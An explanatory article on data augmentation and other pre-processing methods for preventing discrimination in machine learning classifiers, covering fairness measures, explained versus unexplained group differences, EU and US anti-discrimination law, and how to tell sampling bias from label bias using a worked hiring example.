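# Data augmentation for preventing discrimination and identifying the source of bias in machine learning

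## What the method does and how discrimination is measured

Data augmentation adds altered or artificially generated examples to the data used to train a machine learning model. Engineers often use it to make a model more accurate when real examples are scarce. Fairness researchers use it to stop a model trained on past decisions about people from repeating the discrimination in those decisions. Most of these models are classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants who are likely to repay and those who are not. A developer trains a classifier on records of past cases. Each record contains some features (a person's education, income or work history), a label that gives the outcome, and often a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the decision should not wrongfully depend.

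### How a classifier picks up discrimination

Training adjusts a classifier to match the recorded labels as closely as possible, whether the past decisions behind them were made for good or bad reasons. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes an employment bureau that wants to automate part of its matching of candidates to jobs. The bureau counts a match as a success if the company hired the applicant, and for senior posts companies have systematically favoured white men. A model trained on those records will favour them too. Amazon had this problem with a system its engineers began building in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five. The system was trained on ten years of the company's recruiting data, and by 2015 the engineers had noticed that it preferred men.

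In an invented example used throughout, a firm has considered 100 men and 100 women for similar jobs and recorded who was qualified and whom it hired.

| Group | Qualified | Qualified and hired | Unqualified | Unqualified and hired | Hired in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 100 women | 40 | 25 | 60 | 5 | 30 |

Many classifiers give each case a score that estimates the probability of the favourable outcome for someone with those features. The best estimate from the firm's records is the share of similar people it hired before, so qualified men score 50/60, or 0.83, and qualified women 25/40, or 0.63. Unqualified men score 0.25 and unqualified women 0.08. If the firm receives 200 new applicants with the same make-up and fills 60 posts by taking the highest scores first, it will hire all 60 qualified men and none of the 40 qualified women. The old managers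 hired 25 of 40 qualified women, so a model that accurately estimates their hiring rates can still produce harsher results than they did.

Deleting the column that records sex may not prevent discrimination if another feature is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about the protected attribute. In this table, deletion would work because qualification would be the only feature left. The firm hired 75 of its 100 qualified applicants, so every qualified person would score 0.75. Real records usually contain more features. Suppose the file also shows whether an applicant once played in a women's sports league, and that every woman had and no man had. A model trained without the sex column would still score qualified women 0.63, as before, because the firm hired only 25 of the 40 qualified applicants who had played in the league.

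A classifier can infer a protected attribute from many features that are each only weakly correlated with it. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of browsing histories. When they wrote it, visiting pinterest.com had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to identify anyone's gender. But a browsing history contains many such correlations, and together they can identify gender fairly well. If a developer removes the protected attribute from a classifier that relied on it, retraining will tend to reconstruct the attribute from the other features, and the new classifier will behave much like the old one. The chapter also describes a fictitious start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA encodes ancestry, which correlates with income in some countries, and removing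 a few genetic markers would not remove the information about ancestry.

Lenders used proxies for race long before machine learning. In a practice known as redlining, American lenders refused mortgages in zip codes where mostly minorities lived, without needing to ask about anyone's race. In *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) call this indirect discrimination. Discrimination is direct when the decision-maker openly uses the protected attribute. They warn that deleting the attribute does not prevent indirect discrimination and may conceal it. Kamiran and Calders found in their experiments that removing the protected attribute did not always remove the discrimination, and they named this the redlining effect. They also cite Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which covers unfavourable treatment based on a characteristic that generally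 belongs to one sex, so an employer who only dropped the sex column could still break the law.

Deleting a sensitive attribute can also cause harm. *Classification* gives the example of medication that legitimately depends on race because race correlates with some underlying cause. A prescribing model forced to ignore race could then harm the patient. Without the attribute, an organisation also cannot compare how its model treats different groups to check for discrimination.

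### Repairing the data before training

Developers can try to reduce discrimination by changing the training data (pre-processing), the learning algorithm (in-processing) or the finished model's decisions (post-processing). Calmon and colleagues regard pre-processing as the most flexible of the three because any classifier can learn from a repaired dataset. The owner can also release the repaired dataset for others to use.

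Data augmentation is a form of pre-processing. Two older forms, relabelling and reweighting, work on existing records. Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes the recorded outcome of selected people, for instance by marking some rejected female applicants as hired. Reweighting keeps the labels but makes some records count more than others during training. Augmentation keeps the real records unchanged and adds new ones. The new records may be altered copies of real ones or entirely generated. The developer may add them throughout the dataset or only to one group-label cell, meaning all the records that share a protected attribute value and a label, such as hired women.

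Adding records changes what the model learns, just as rewriting them does. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. New records shift the weight of each cell in training, which moves the classifier's boundary between acceptance and rejection. If the synthetic people differ from real ones, that difference can also introduce a new bias. An evenly balanced mixture is not necessarily the best one, especially when the developer also wants to keep the model accurate.

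Scarone, Viola and colleagues (2025) reject synthetic changes altogether. In *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, they argue that changing a person's address, race or gender in a dataset makes no sense, and they only delete real records and find more of them. Their objection is strongest for data meant to describe a population, such as census tables, and weaker for data used only to train a classifier. A synthetic training record doesn't have to pass for a real person. It is an example of the outcome a person with those features should receive, so it should be judged by whether that outcome is right.

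### Three measures of the gap between groups

A developer needs a numerical measure to tell whether a dataset or model treats groups differently and whether augmentation has helped. The protected attribute A is 1 for the privileged group, which receives the favourable outcome more often in the data, and 0 for the unprivileged group. Y = 1 denotes the favourable outcome in the records, and Ŷ = 1 denotes the classifier's prediction of that outcome.

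The simplest measure is the parity gap, also called the statistical parity difference: the privileged group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the unprivileged group's.

$$\text{parity gap} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)$$

For a dataset instead of a model, put Y in place of Ŷ. The gap runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that both groups receive the favourable outcome at the same rate, and a negative value means that the group labelled privileged in fact does worse. (Some authors subtract in the other order, or report only the size of the gap without its sign, so the convention is worth checking before comparing figures.)

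The firm in the table hired 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so its parity gap is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Kamiran and Calders relate this measure to the standard test for a difference between two proportions, which divides the gap by its standard error. Here the standard error is about 0.067 and the gap is about 4.5 times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test measures the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than its size, so even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a very large dataset.

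The Adult dataset, a widely used example, is a table of 32,561 people drawn from United States census data that records, among other things, whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Scarone and colleagues count 1,179 high earners among its 10,771 women (10.9%) and 6,662 among its 21,790 men (30.6%), a parity gap of just under 0.20. They imagine a bank that uses the table to decide on loans and treats a high income as the sign of a good borrower. A model that copied the pattern would approve women at little more than a third of the rate for men. With the simplest repair, relabelling alone, the bank would have to raise the number of women marked as high earners from 1,179 to 3,296 to match the men's rate.

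The parity gap doesn't account for who deserved which decision. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan, a perfectly accurate lender would show a parity gap of 0.20. Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Its parity gap is zero, but more of its hires from the second group will be unsuited to the work and perform worse, so the company's careless selection will have created a poor track record for that group.

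Two further measures therefore compare people whose true outcome is the same. The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 whom it accepts by mistake. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the groups' true positive rates:

$$\text{equal opportunity gap} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0)$$

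The average odds gap brings in the false positives as well. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, the paper that introduced IBM's open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, define it as the mean of the two differences:

$$\text{average odds gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{TPR}_{1} - \text{TPR}_{0}) + (\text{FPR}_{1} - \text{FPR}_{0})\big]$$

Here TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates, and the subscripts for the groups. The average odds gap can mislead because it averages signed differences, which can cancel out. If the privileged group's true positive rate is 0.2 higher and its false positive rate 0.2 lower, the gap is zero, although the classifier is more accurate for that group on both rates. It is safer to look at the two differences separately.

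Both measures also inherit any flaws in Y. A classifier that reproduces the firm's hiring decisions exactly makes no mistakes when measured against the firm's own records. Its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 for both men and women, so the equal opportunity and average odds gaps are zero, while the parity gap stays at 0.30. If the true outcome is instead being qualified, the same classifier accepts 50 of 60 qualified men and 25 of 40 qualified women, an equal opportunity gap of about 0.21. It also accepts 10 of 40 unqualified men and 5 of 60 unqualified women, a difference of about 0.17, which makes the average odds gap about 0.19. Where managers' prejudice has shaped the labels, an equal opportunity gap of zero against those labels therefore doesn't show that the classifier is fair. *Classification* advises that if nobody can agree on an adequate outcome to predict,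 it may be right not to use a trained classifier for the purpose.

Researchers have proposed many more measures. AI Fairness 360 included more than 71 at its release, and Bellamy and colleagues say that none is best for every setting. Citing earlier work, they add that no method can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. The three measures given here are still in common use. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls equality of acceptance rates, of true positive rates, and of both error rates together standard notions of fairness. For simplicity, each measure compares two groups along one attribute. Scarone and colleagues point out that a dataset can be fair between men and women, and between racial groups, and still disadvantage Black women, so a developer who has removed a disparity along one attribute may also have to check combinations of attributes.

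### The flipped copy and the order of work

*Data Augmentation for Discrimination Prevention and Bias Disambiguation* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the augmentation method from which much of the later work starts. For every real record, the method adds a copy with the same features and the same label but the opposite protected attribute. For example, a hired man gains a female counterpart who was also hired, and a rejected woman gains a male counterpart who was also rejected. In the enlarged data, the protected attribute no longer predicts the label. According to *FairGen* (2022), the intuition is that a model trained on this data should lose its bias along with that correlation.

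The method is meant both to prevent discrimination and to do what the paper's title calls "bias disambiguation", which means using the augmented data to find out where a gap came from. The source matters because two different problems can leave the same gap in the firm's records. With sampling bias, the records lack some people, such as strong female candidates who applied through an agency whose files nobody kept. With label bias, the records may be complete, but the decisions in them are prejudiced. Gathering more records would help with the missing candidates, but if managers were turning down qualified women, more records of their decisions would only add more of the same prejudice.

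The developer therefore has to work in a certain order, starting by deciding which differences between the groups are wrongful. Some of the firm's gap of 0.30 may be an explained difference, one that follows from a legitimate ground such as qualification. The developer then diagnoses whether the wrongful part comes from missing people, prejudiced labels, or both. This is often the weakest step in practice. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues complain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that biases in data remain understudied, which has held back the development of good methods for detecting them. It makes sense to choose and carry out an augmentation only after this diagnosis, with particular care if the other features contain proxies. Last, the developer trains a model on the augmented data and tests it on real, unaltered records that were not used in training, a rule Kamiran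 and Calders insisted on in all their experiments.

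## Deciding which group differences count as discrimination

If the developer adds records until the men and women in the firm's data have the same hiring rate, the whole gap of 0.30 disappears, including any part that arose because more of the men were qualified. The developer therefore has to decide first how much of the gap is wrongful. Calculations can help with that decision only after someone has chosen which grounds for hiring are acceptable.

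### Splitting the gap into two parts

Early methods for repairing data treated every difference between groups as discrimination. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders argued that this overcorrects, using the example of an invented university. A thousand men and a thousand women apply to study either medicine or computer science. Medicine accepts 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, whatever their sex, but 80% of the women apply to medicine and 80% of the men to computer science. Overall, the university admits 36% of the men and 24% of the women. This 12 percentage point gap comes entirely from the applicants' choice of programme.

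They cite a real case with the same pattern. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Within departments, however, there was a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

Žliobaitė and colleagues call a feature explanatory if it correlates with the protected attribute and also gives objective information about the outcome. For each value $e_i$ of that feature, they estimate the acceptance rate that a fair decision-maker would have used, and they set it at the mean of the two groups' actual rates:

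$$P^*(e_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(Y=1 \mid e_i, A=1) + P(Y=1 \mid e_i, A=0)\big]$$

The explained difference then adds up, over all the values, this fair rate times the difference in how common the value is in each group:

$$\text{explained difference} = \sum_i \big[P(e_i \mid A=1) - P(e_i \mid A=0)\big]\,P^*(e_i)$$

The rest of the parity gap is unexplained, and Žliobaitė and colleagues regard only that part as discrimination.

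In the hiring table, the explanatory feature is qualification. The firm hired 50 of 60 qualified men (0.833) and 25 of 40 qualified women (0.625), so the fair rate for qualified people is the average, 0.729. It hired 10 of 40 unqualified men (0.25) and 5 of 60 unqualified women (0.083), for a fair rate of 0.167. Qualified people make up 0.6 of the men and 0.4 of the women, a difference of 0.2, and the difference for unqualified people is −0.2. The explained difference is therefore 0.2 × 0.729 − 0.2 × 0.167 = 0.1125, and the remaining 0.1875 of the 0.30 gap is unexplained.

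The unexplained difference is the average gap between comparable men and women, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. Qualified men were 0.208 ahead of qualified women, and unqualified men were 0.167 ahead of unqualified women. Half of all applicants are qualified, so the average is 0.1875. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so a firm that favoured men among its qualified applicants and women among its unqualified ones could have an unexplained difference of zero. A developer should therefore also look at each gap separately.

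The overall gap can even favour the group that has the lower acceptance rate in every programme. In a second version of the university example, medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science accepts 35% of women and 45% of men. In this version, 80% of the women apply to computer science and 80% of the men to medicine. The university admits 31% of the women and 29% of the men, so a developer who looked only at the parity gap would conclude that women had a slight advantage. Yet the acceptance rate in each programme is 10 percentage points lower for women than for men. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

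Taking the mean of the two groups' rates as the fair rate depends on a particular model of how prejudice works. Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that a decision-maker scores each candidate fairly, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and then applies a cut-off. Only people near the cut-off gain or lose, and about as many men gain as women lose, so the fair rate is roughly midway between the two groups' rates.

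An alternative is to use the combined acceptance rate for men and women. When most of the women apply to medicine, as in the original setting used by Žliobaitė and colleagues, that rate is 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, and the explained part of the 22-point gap rises from 12 points to 15.6. They reject this alternative because medicine's combined rate is low partly due to its many women applicants, whom the university marked down. Using that rate would turn prejudice against women into prejudice against applicants to medicine. They allow that when the number of places is fixed, as in many hiring rounds, it may be more reasonable to keep the total number of acceptances constant. The choice hardly matters in the hiring table, where combined rates of 0.75 and 0.15 would make the explained part 0.12 instead of 0.1125.

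Žliobaitė and colleagues tested whether the older methods overshoot by running two of them, one that relabels records and one that deletes and duplicates them, on the Adult data and on 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census. Relabelling brought the overall gap in the Adult data to zero, but it put men behind comparable women if marital status counts as a legitimate explanation of income, and to a lesser extent if age or weekly working hours does. On the Dutch data, both methods overshot when education was the explanatory feature. The adapted versions, which correct the data separately for each value of the explanatory feature, removed the unexplained difference and kept the explained one. These versions can also handle several explanatory features if the developer first combines them into one. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders later published a journal version, *Quantifying explainable discrimination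 and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (2013).

### Whether the feature is a legitimate ground

These results depend on accepting marital status, age or education as a good reason for a difference in income. The formula cannot test whether the reason is good, since it produces a number for any feature. In the Adult data, a feature called "relationship" explains a large part of the income gap between men and women, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife". Žliobaitė and colleagues remark that these values clearly capture gender and leave it to lawyers to decide whether the feature is acceptable. In their method, the law or an expert in the field must nominate the explanatory feature.

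A feature explains part of a gap only if the groups differ on it, so any feature that does so is also, to some degree, a proxy for group membership. In the Adult data, for example, race explains none of the income gap between men and women because the racial mix of the two groups is similar. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) gives three conditions for a legitimate feature in lending. It must reflect the applicant's ability to repay, fair lending rules must permit it, and it must not be a strong proxy for a protected attribute. Income and credit score usually meet these conditions, while home address, college and some occupations usually do not. Žliobaitė and colleagues are more willing to keep a feature like postcode, which is informative about house prices as well as race, and remove only the racial part of its influence. This preserves more accuracy, but the developer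 must be able to separate the two.

Courts also disagree with employers about what is relevant. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a large consultancy that screened out job applicants with criminal records, which correlated with race in its data. By their account, the court found the screening discriminatory because a past conviction was not relevant at that stage of hiring.

Even a feature that clearly matters for the job may reflect earlier discrimination. Suppose that the firm's applicants include many of its own former trainees, that its training scheme favoured men, and that without this favouritism 50 of the men would have been qualified instead of 60. The difference in qualification that the firm could fairly cite would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1. The explained part would fall to about 0.056, leaving 0.244 of the 0.30 gap to remove. If the firm's favouritism accounted for the entire difference,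 all 0.30 would be wrongful. The hiring table is the same in each case, so a developer has to find out from other sources how people became qualified.

The Berkeley figures have the same limit. They are good evidence against the accusation that admissions committees favoured men, but they do not show why women applied to the more competitive departments. If schools or advisers had steered women there, discrimination would still have caused part of the gap, although not discrimination by the committees.

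The firm's own managers might also have judged who was qualified. If they underrated capable women, the column that the formula treats as objective already contains their prejudice. Žliobaitė and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that past decision-makers discriminated directly on the protected attribute and that the historical data contain no hidden discrimination through other features. This is a strong assumption for real records, and it should be checked before anyone relies on the 0.1125. An independent test or professional licence is better evidence of qualification than an interviewer's rating.

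### How equal the repaired data should be

There are three main views on what the repaired data should look like. One is that the favourable outcome should be equally common in both groups. Another is that it should be equally common among comparable members of the two groups. A third is that experts should decide how large a gap to permit. The first two give quite different results for the firm's 200 applicants, shown here on the assumption that the firm hires unqualified men and unqualified women each at a rate of 0.167 in both cases.

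| Rule | Men hired | Women hired | Parity gap | Rate for qualified men | Rate for qualified women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's past decisions | 60 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Equal among comparable people | 50.4 | 39.2 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Equal overall | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Equal overall rates require the firm to prefer a qualified woman to an equally qualified man, which Žliobaitė and colleagues call reverse discrimination. But the case for equal overall rates is strong when the recorded differences between groups are mostly measurement errors. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a hospital survey in which interviewers judge whether patients are anxious. If patients around Eindhoven appear more anxious because one interviewer there diagnoses anxiety more readily, it makes sense to assume that the true rates are equal. Equal overall rates are also attractive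 when there is no reliable record of who deserved what. For that reason, Ceccon and colleagues consider the parity gap especially relevant in employment, credit and criminal justice.

Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, show that several well-known fairness criteria are cases of one condition, which they name conditional parity. It requires that decisions not depend on the protected attribute among people who are alike in some chosen respect. If no such respect is chosen, the parity gap must be zero. If the chosen respect is the true outcome, true and false positive rates must be equal across groups. Much of the disagreement about which fairness measure is right is therefore about which people to treat as comparable, and the qualification column in the hiring table raises the same question. A finer definition of "comparable"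 also leaves fewer people in each category, and Calmon and colleagues warn that the categories must stay large enough to support valid statistics.

Scarone and colleagues take the third view. An expert may judge a difference between groups to be a genuine pattern in society rather than discrimination, so their repair method accepts a target difference other than zero. Calmon and colleagues also let the user choose the rate of favourable outcomes in the repaired data, after consulting experts, the people affected and the law. This approach is flexible and has the practical advantage of making someone write down a number and defend it, but it doesn't settle what the number should be. A genuine pattern in society may itself result from discrimination, and an expert with years in the field may be used to it.

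For most hiring and lending decisions, equality among comparable people seems the best starting point, provided the developer can defend the feature that makes them comparable. Where that feature is doubtful, it is more honest to calculate the wrongful part of the difference both ways, which gives 0.1875 if qualification is accepted and 0.30 if it is not, and to show both figures to whoever is responsible for the decision. The choice also affects which method is suitable. For example, flipping the protected attribute of every record leaves in place any difference that arises through qualification, so it suits a developer who accepts that feature as legitimate.

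### What the law treats as discrimination

Legal systems make a similar distinction to the one in the formula, but they attach different consequences to it. American lawyers call direct discrimination disparate treatment. They call indirect discrimination disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule works against one group, whether or not anyone intended it to. In EU law, an employer can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Weerts and Binns (2024) explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that direct discrimination generally has no such defence, so deploying an algorithm that discriminates directly will usually be unlawful in itself.

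An explained difference is thus at most a defence against a claim of indirect discrimination, and an employer may need that defence even after a careful repair. American agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, which flags possible discrimination when one group's success rate is less than 0.8 of another's. The firm's past decisions give a ratio of 0.5. If the developer removes only the unexplained part of the gap, the ratio rises to 0.78, which is just below 0.8. The firm would still have to show that qualification is a proper requirement for the job.

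Accuracy alone does not justify using a protected attribute. Men have more traffic accidents than women, so insurers used to charge them more. In March 2011 the European Court of Justice decided that insurers could no longer charge women less from December 2012. Kamiran and Calders also describe a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with a mortgage after a job loss, so it uses ethnicity as a proxy because the two correlate. This would be illegal even though it could make the bank's predictions more accurate and its lending more profitable.

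Proxies fall between the two legal categories. In the earlier example, only women had played in the women's sports league, so a model that marks down league players marks down only women. Weerts and Binns discuss recent scholarship that would apply the stricter rules on direct discrimination to various kinds of algorithmic decision, so that those decisions could no longer be justified. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, define direct discrimination as a direct causal effect of the protected attribute on the decision, and induced discrimination as a change in the influence of features associated with that attribute. League membership fits the second definition because it has no influence on a model trained with the sex column but gains some when a developer deletes that column.

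Equal results do not rule out direct discrimination either. Popoola and Sheppard describe a lender that judges men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history. They say the United States' Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits this even if the lender approves men and women at the same rate. A parity gap of zero is therefore weak legal protection. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) subtitle *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* "Or Why the Law ...", which is a caution against using a fairness measure as a legal test.

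### Using protected attributes to correct bias

A developer usually needs to know people's protected attributes to find and repair a gap, and the law limits that too. In the European Union, the main rules are in the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including many systems for hiring and credit scoring, to look for, prevent and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues complained in 2025 that the Act doesn't define how to do this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems classified as high-risk by their use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices.

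The same regulation widened the permission to use sensitive data for correcting bias. Its new Article 4a covers the special categories defined in EU data protection law, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them. Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to secure the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. Providers of other AI systems, and organisations that use AI systems, may now do so under the same conditions, though Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias.

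A provider may use real sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. If ethnicity is recorded as one of two values, a developer can build a flipped dataset without knowing anyone's real ethnicity, because every record appears once with each value. But the developer needs real values to find out whether past decisions disadvantaged an ethnic group and to test the finished model, so developers are most likely to need this permission for measurement. The provider must delete the data afterwards, which could make it harder to test the system again a year later.

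American policy has moved away from enforcing rules against indirect discrimination, known as disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau had never taken this position in nearly 50 years, and it issued the rule despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, according to another firm, Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement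 Standards* (2026). Employers are in a different position because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An executive order can stop agencies from pursuing such cases, but it cannot repeal the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue.

Disparate treatment remains unlawful in both fields, which creates a legal risk for the repair. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that using the protected attribute as a model input may qualify as disparate treatment, even when the purpose and effect are to reduce disparate impact. It is less clear how a court would treat a developer who uses sex or race only to prepare the training data and then withholds the column from the model. A good argument for this approach is that the model treats applicants who differ only in sex or race the same way. But the developer has still shaped the model with the groups in mind, and the bureau's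 2026 rule restricts lending programmes that select customers by race, sex or religion, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. Withholding the column also weakens the repair. Calmon and colleagues show that a model given the attribute will reproduce each group's outcome rates in the repaired data if it fits that data well, but that this does not hold in general for a model without the attribute.

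## Finding out whether a gap comes from missing people or prejudiced labels

After deciding which part of the gap is wrongful, the developer needs to find out what produced it. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues, 2018) defines two main causes. Sampling bias arises when a person's chance of appearing in the records depends on both their group and their outcome. Label bias arises when the protected attribute affects a person's label in a way the facts do not justify. The paper's example of label bias is a school dataset that uses suspensions to show which children misbehave. American schools suspend or expel Black and Latino children more often than white children for similar behaviour, so the labels would exaggerate how often Black and Latino children misbehave.

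Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, describe a real case of prejudiced labels and a possible case of missing people. A widely used American healthcare algorithm treated the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so the labels understated their illness. In the Netherlands, the tax administration used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefit to audit, and its training data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens for the same conduct, then foreign fraudsters were over-represented in the data and Dutch ones were missing. Favier and colleagues present this explanation of the scandal as plausible but not established.

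### Two histories behind one record

The firm's records show 30 women hired and 70 rejected. Suppose the women who applied deserved to be hired as often as the men, 60% of the time. The records could then have arisen in two different ways.

In the first, the missing-hires history, 175 women applied. The managers rightly hired 105 of them (60%), but the files of 75 hired women were later lost. In the second, the wrongful-rejections history, 100 women applied and every file survives. Sixty of the women deserved to be hired, but the managers rejected 30 of those 60.

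Mixtures are possible too. If *m* hired women are missing and the managers wrongly rejected *w* women, the true rate comes to 60% whenever

$$w = 30 - 0.4m$$

For example, 50 missing hires and 10 wrongful rejections would give 90 deserving women out of 150. Every five additional missing hires replace two wrongful rejections, and the recorded counts of hired and rejected women stay the same.

Adding records of hired women corrects for missing hires, while relabelling corrects wrongful rejections. A developer who relabels 30 women when the problem is lost files will teach the model to hire 30 people whom the firm was right to reject. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) put known biases into fairly balanced student data and found that reweighting the records worked well against sampling bias, whereas relabelling introduced new unfairness.

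### What the features can reveal

The counts cannot distinguish the two histories, but the applicants' other features might. If the loss of files depended only on sex and outcome, the firm was right to reject the women recorded as rejected, and they should resemble the rejected men. If the managers wrongly rejected 30 deserving women, some of the rejected women should resemble hired men.

This comparison assumes that features relate to true merit in the same way in both groups, so that a deserving woman is as likely to hold the qualification as a deserving man. Since both histories also give men and women the same true hiring rate, the assumption makes the two sets of applicants alike in everything the firm recorded.

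Among the men, 50 of the 60 who were hired (0.83) and 10 of the 40 who were rejected (0.25) were qualified. If 0.83 of deserving women and 0.25 of undeserving women are also qualified, we can calculate how many qualified women the record should contain under each explanation for the gap.

| | Qualified among 30 hired women | Qualified among 70 rejected women | Recorded hiring rate of qualified women |
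|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hires | 25 | 17.5 | 0.59 |
| Wrongful rejections | 25 | 35 | 0.42 |
| The firm's actual record | 25 | 15 | 0.63 |

The firm's record is close to what would remain if files of hired women had been lost. Losing those files lowers the recorded hiring rate of qualified women just as prejudice would, so the gap between qualified women and qualified men in the same table does not by itself show prejudice.

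The diagnosis depends on the assumption holding. Suppose the wrongful-rejections history is what happened, and the managers who rejected the women also judged who was qualified. If they marked as unqualified 20 of the 35 qualified women they rejected, the record would match the firm's table exactly. The developer would then search for missing files when none were missing.

The comparison also fails if the loss of files depended on more than sex and outcome. If the recruitment agency whose files went missing handled only the strongest women, the hired women still on record will look weaker than the hired men. Legast and colleagues cite research showing that less-qualified women are less likely than similarly qualified men to apply for jobs in male-typed fields. In that case, the missing women are mostly ones the firm would have rejected.

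### Which histories a record can rule out

Favier and colleagues formalise this kind of reasoning. In their fair-world framework, a biasing process distorts an imagined world, in which some fairness condition holds, into the data the developer sees. The aim is a model that would be accurate in the fair world. They study two biasing processes. Label bias changes some people's labels, with a probability that depends only on their group and true label. Sampling bias, which they call selection bias, removes some people, with a probability that also depends only on group and label. They consider two kinds of fair world, one in which both groups have equal rates of the favourable outcome and one in which people with the same features have the same chance of it whatever their group.

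Take equal rates and label bias first. If the managers recognised a fixed share of deserving women, whatever those women's features, then no kind of woman can have a recorded hiring rate above that share. The recorded rate for qualified women is 0.625, so the managers must have recognised at least 62.5% of deserving women. The true rate for women can therefore be at most 0.30/0.625, or 0.48. In general, the true rate *p* for any group *a* must satisfy

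$$1 - \frac{P(Y=0 \mid a)}{\max_x P(Y=0 \mid x, a)} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{P(Y=1 \mid a)}{\max_x P(Y=1 \mid x, a)}$$

where the probabilities come from the recorded data and *x* runs over the possible combinations of features. For the firm, the range is 0.24 to 0.48 for women and 0.47 to 0.72 for men. This rules out the wrongful-rejections history as first told, because it needs a true rate of 0.60 for women. It does not rule out label bias altogether. The ranges just overlap, so both sexes could have had a true rate of about 0.47 or 0.48 if the managers had also hired nearly a quarter of the undeserving men.

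That conclusion rests on records of only 40 qualified women. Even if all 40 deserved to be hired and the managers had a 50% chance of recognising each one, they would hire 25 or more by chance about one time in 13. The firm would need far more records than it has to make a reliable diagnosis.

No such test exists for sampling bias. Favier and colleagues prove that if the two groups would have equal rates in a fair world, some pattern of missing people can account for any recorded difference between them. The firm's gap could be explained if a hired woman's file was 3.5 times less likely to survive than a rejected woman's. A developer who assumes equal rates can therefore never rule out missing people as the cause, though they can sometimes rule out label bias.

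The tests change if the developer instead believes that people with the same features should have the same chance. Under label bias, plotting women's recorded rates against men's for each combination of features should give a straight line. Under sampling bias, the odds of the favourable outcome (the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it) should differ between the groups by a constant factor. In the hiring table, the odds for men are 3 times those for women among qualified people and 3.7 times among unqualified people. These factors are close enough to be consistent with sampling bias, particularly as only five unqualified women were hired. Label bias also remains possible, because the table gives only two points, which always lie on a straight line. The developer would need a feature with at least three values to test for it.

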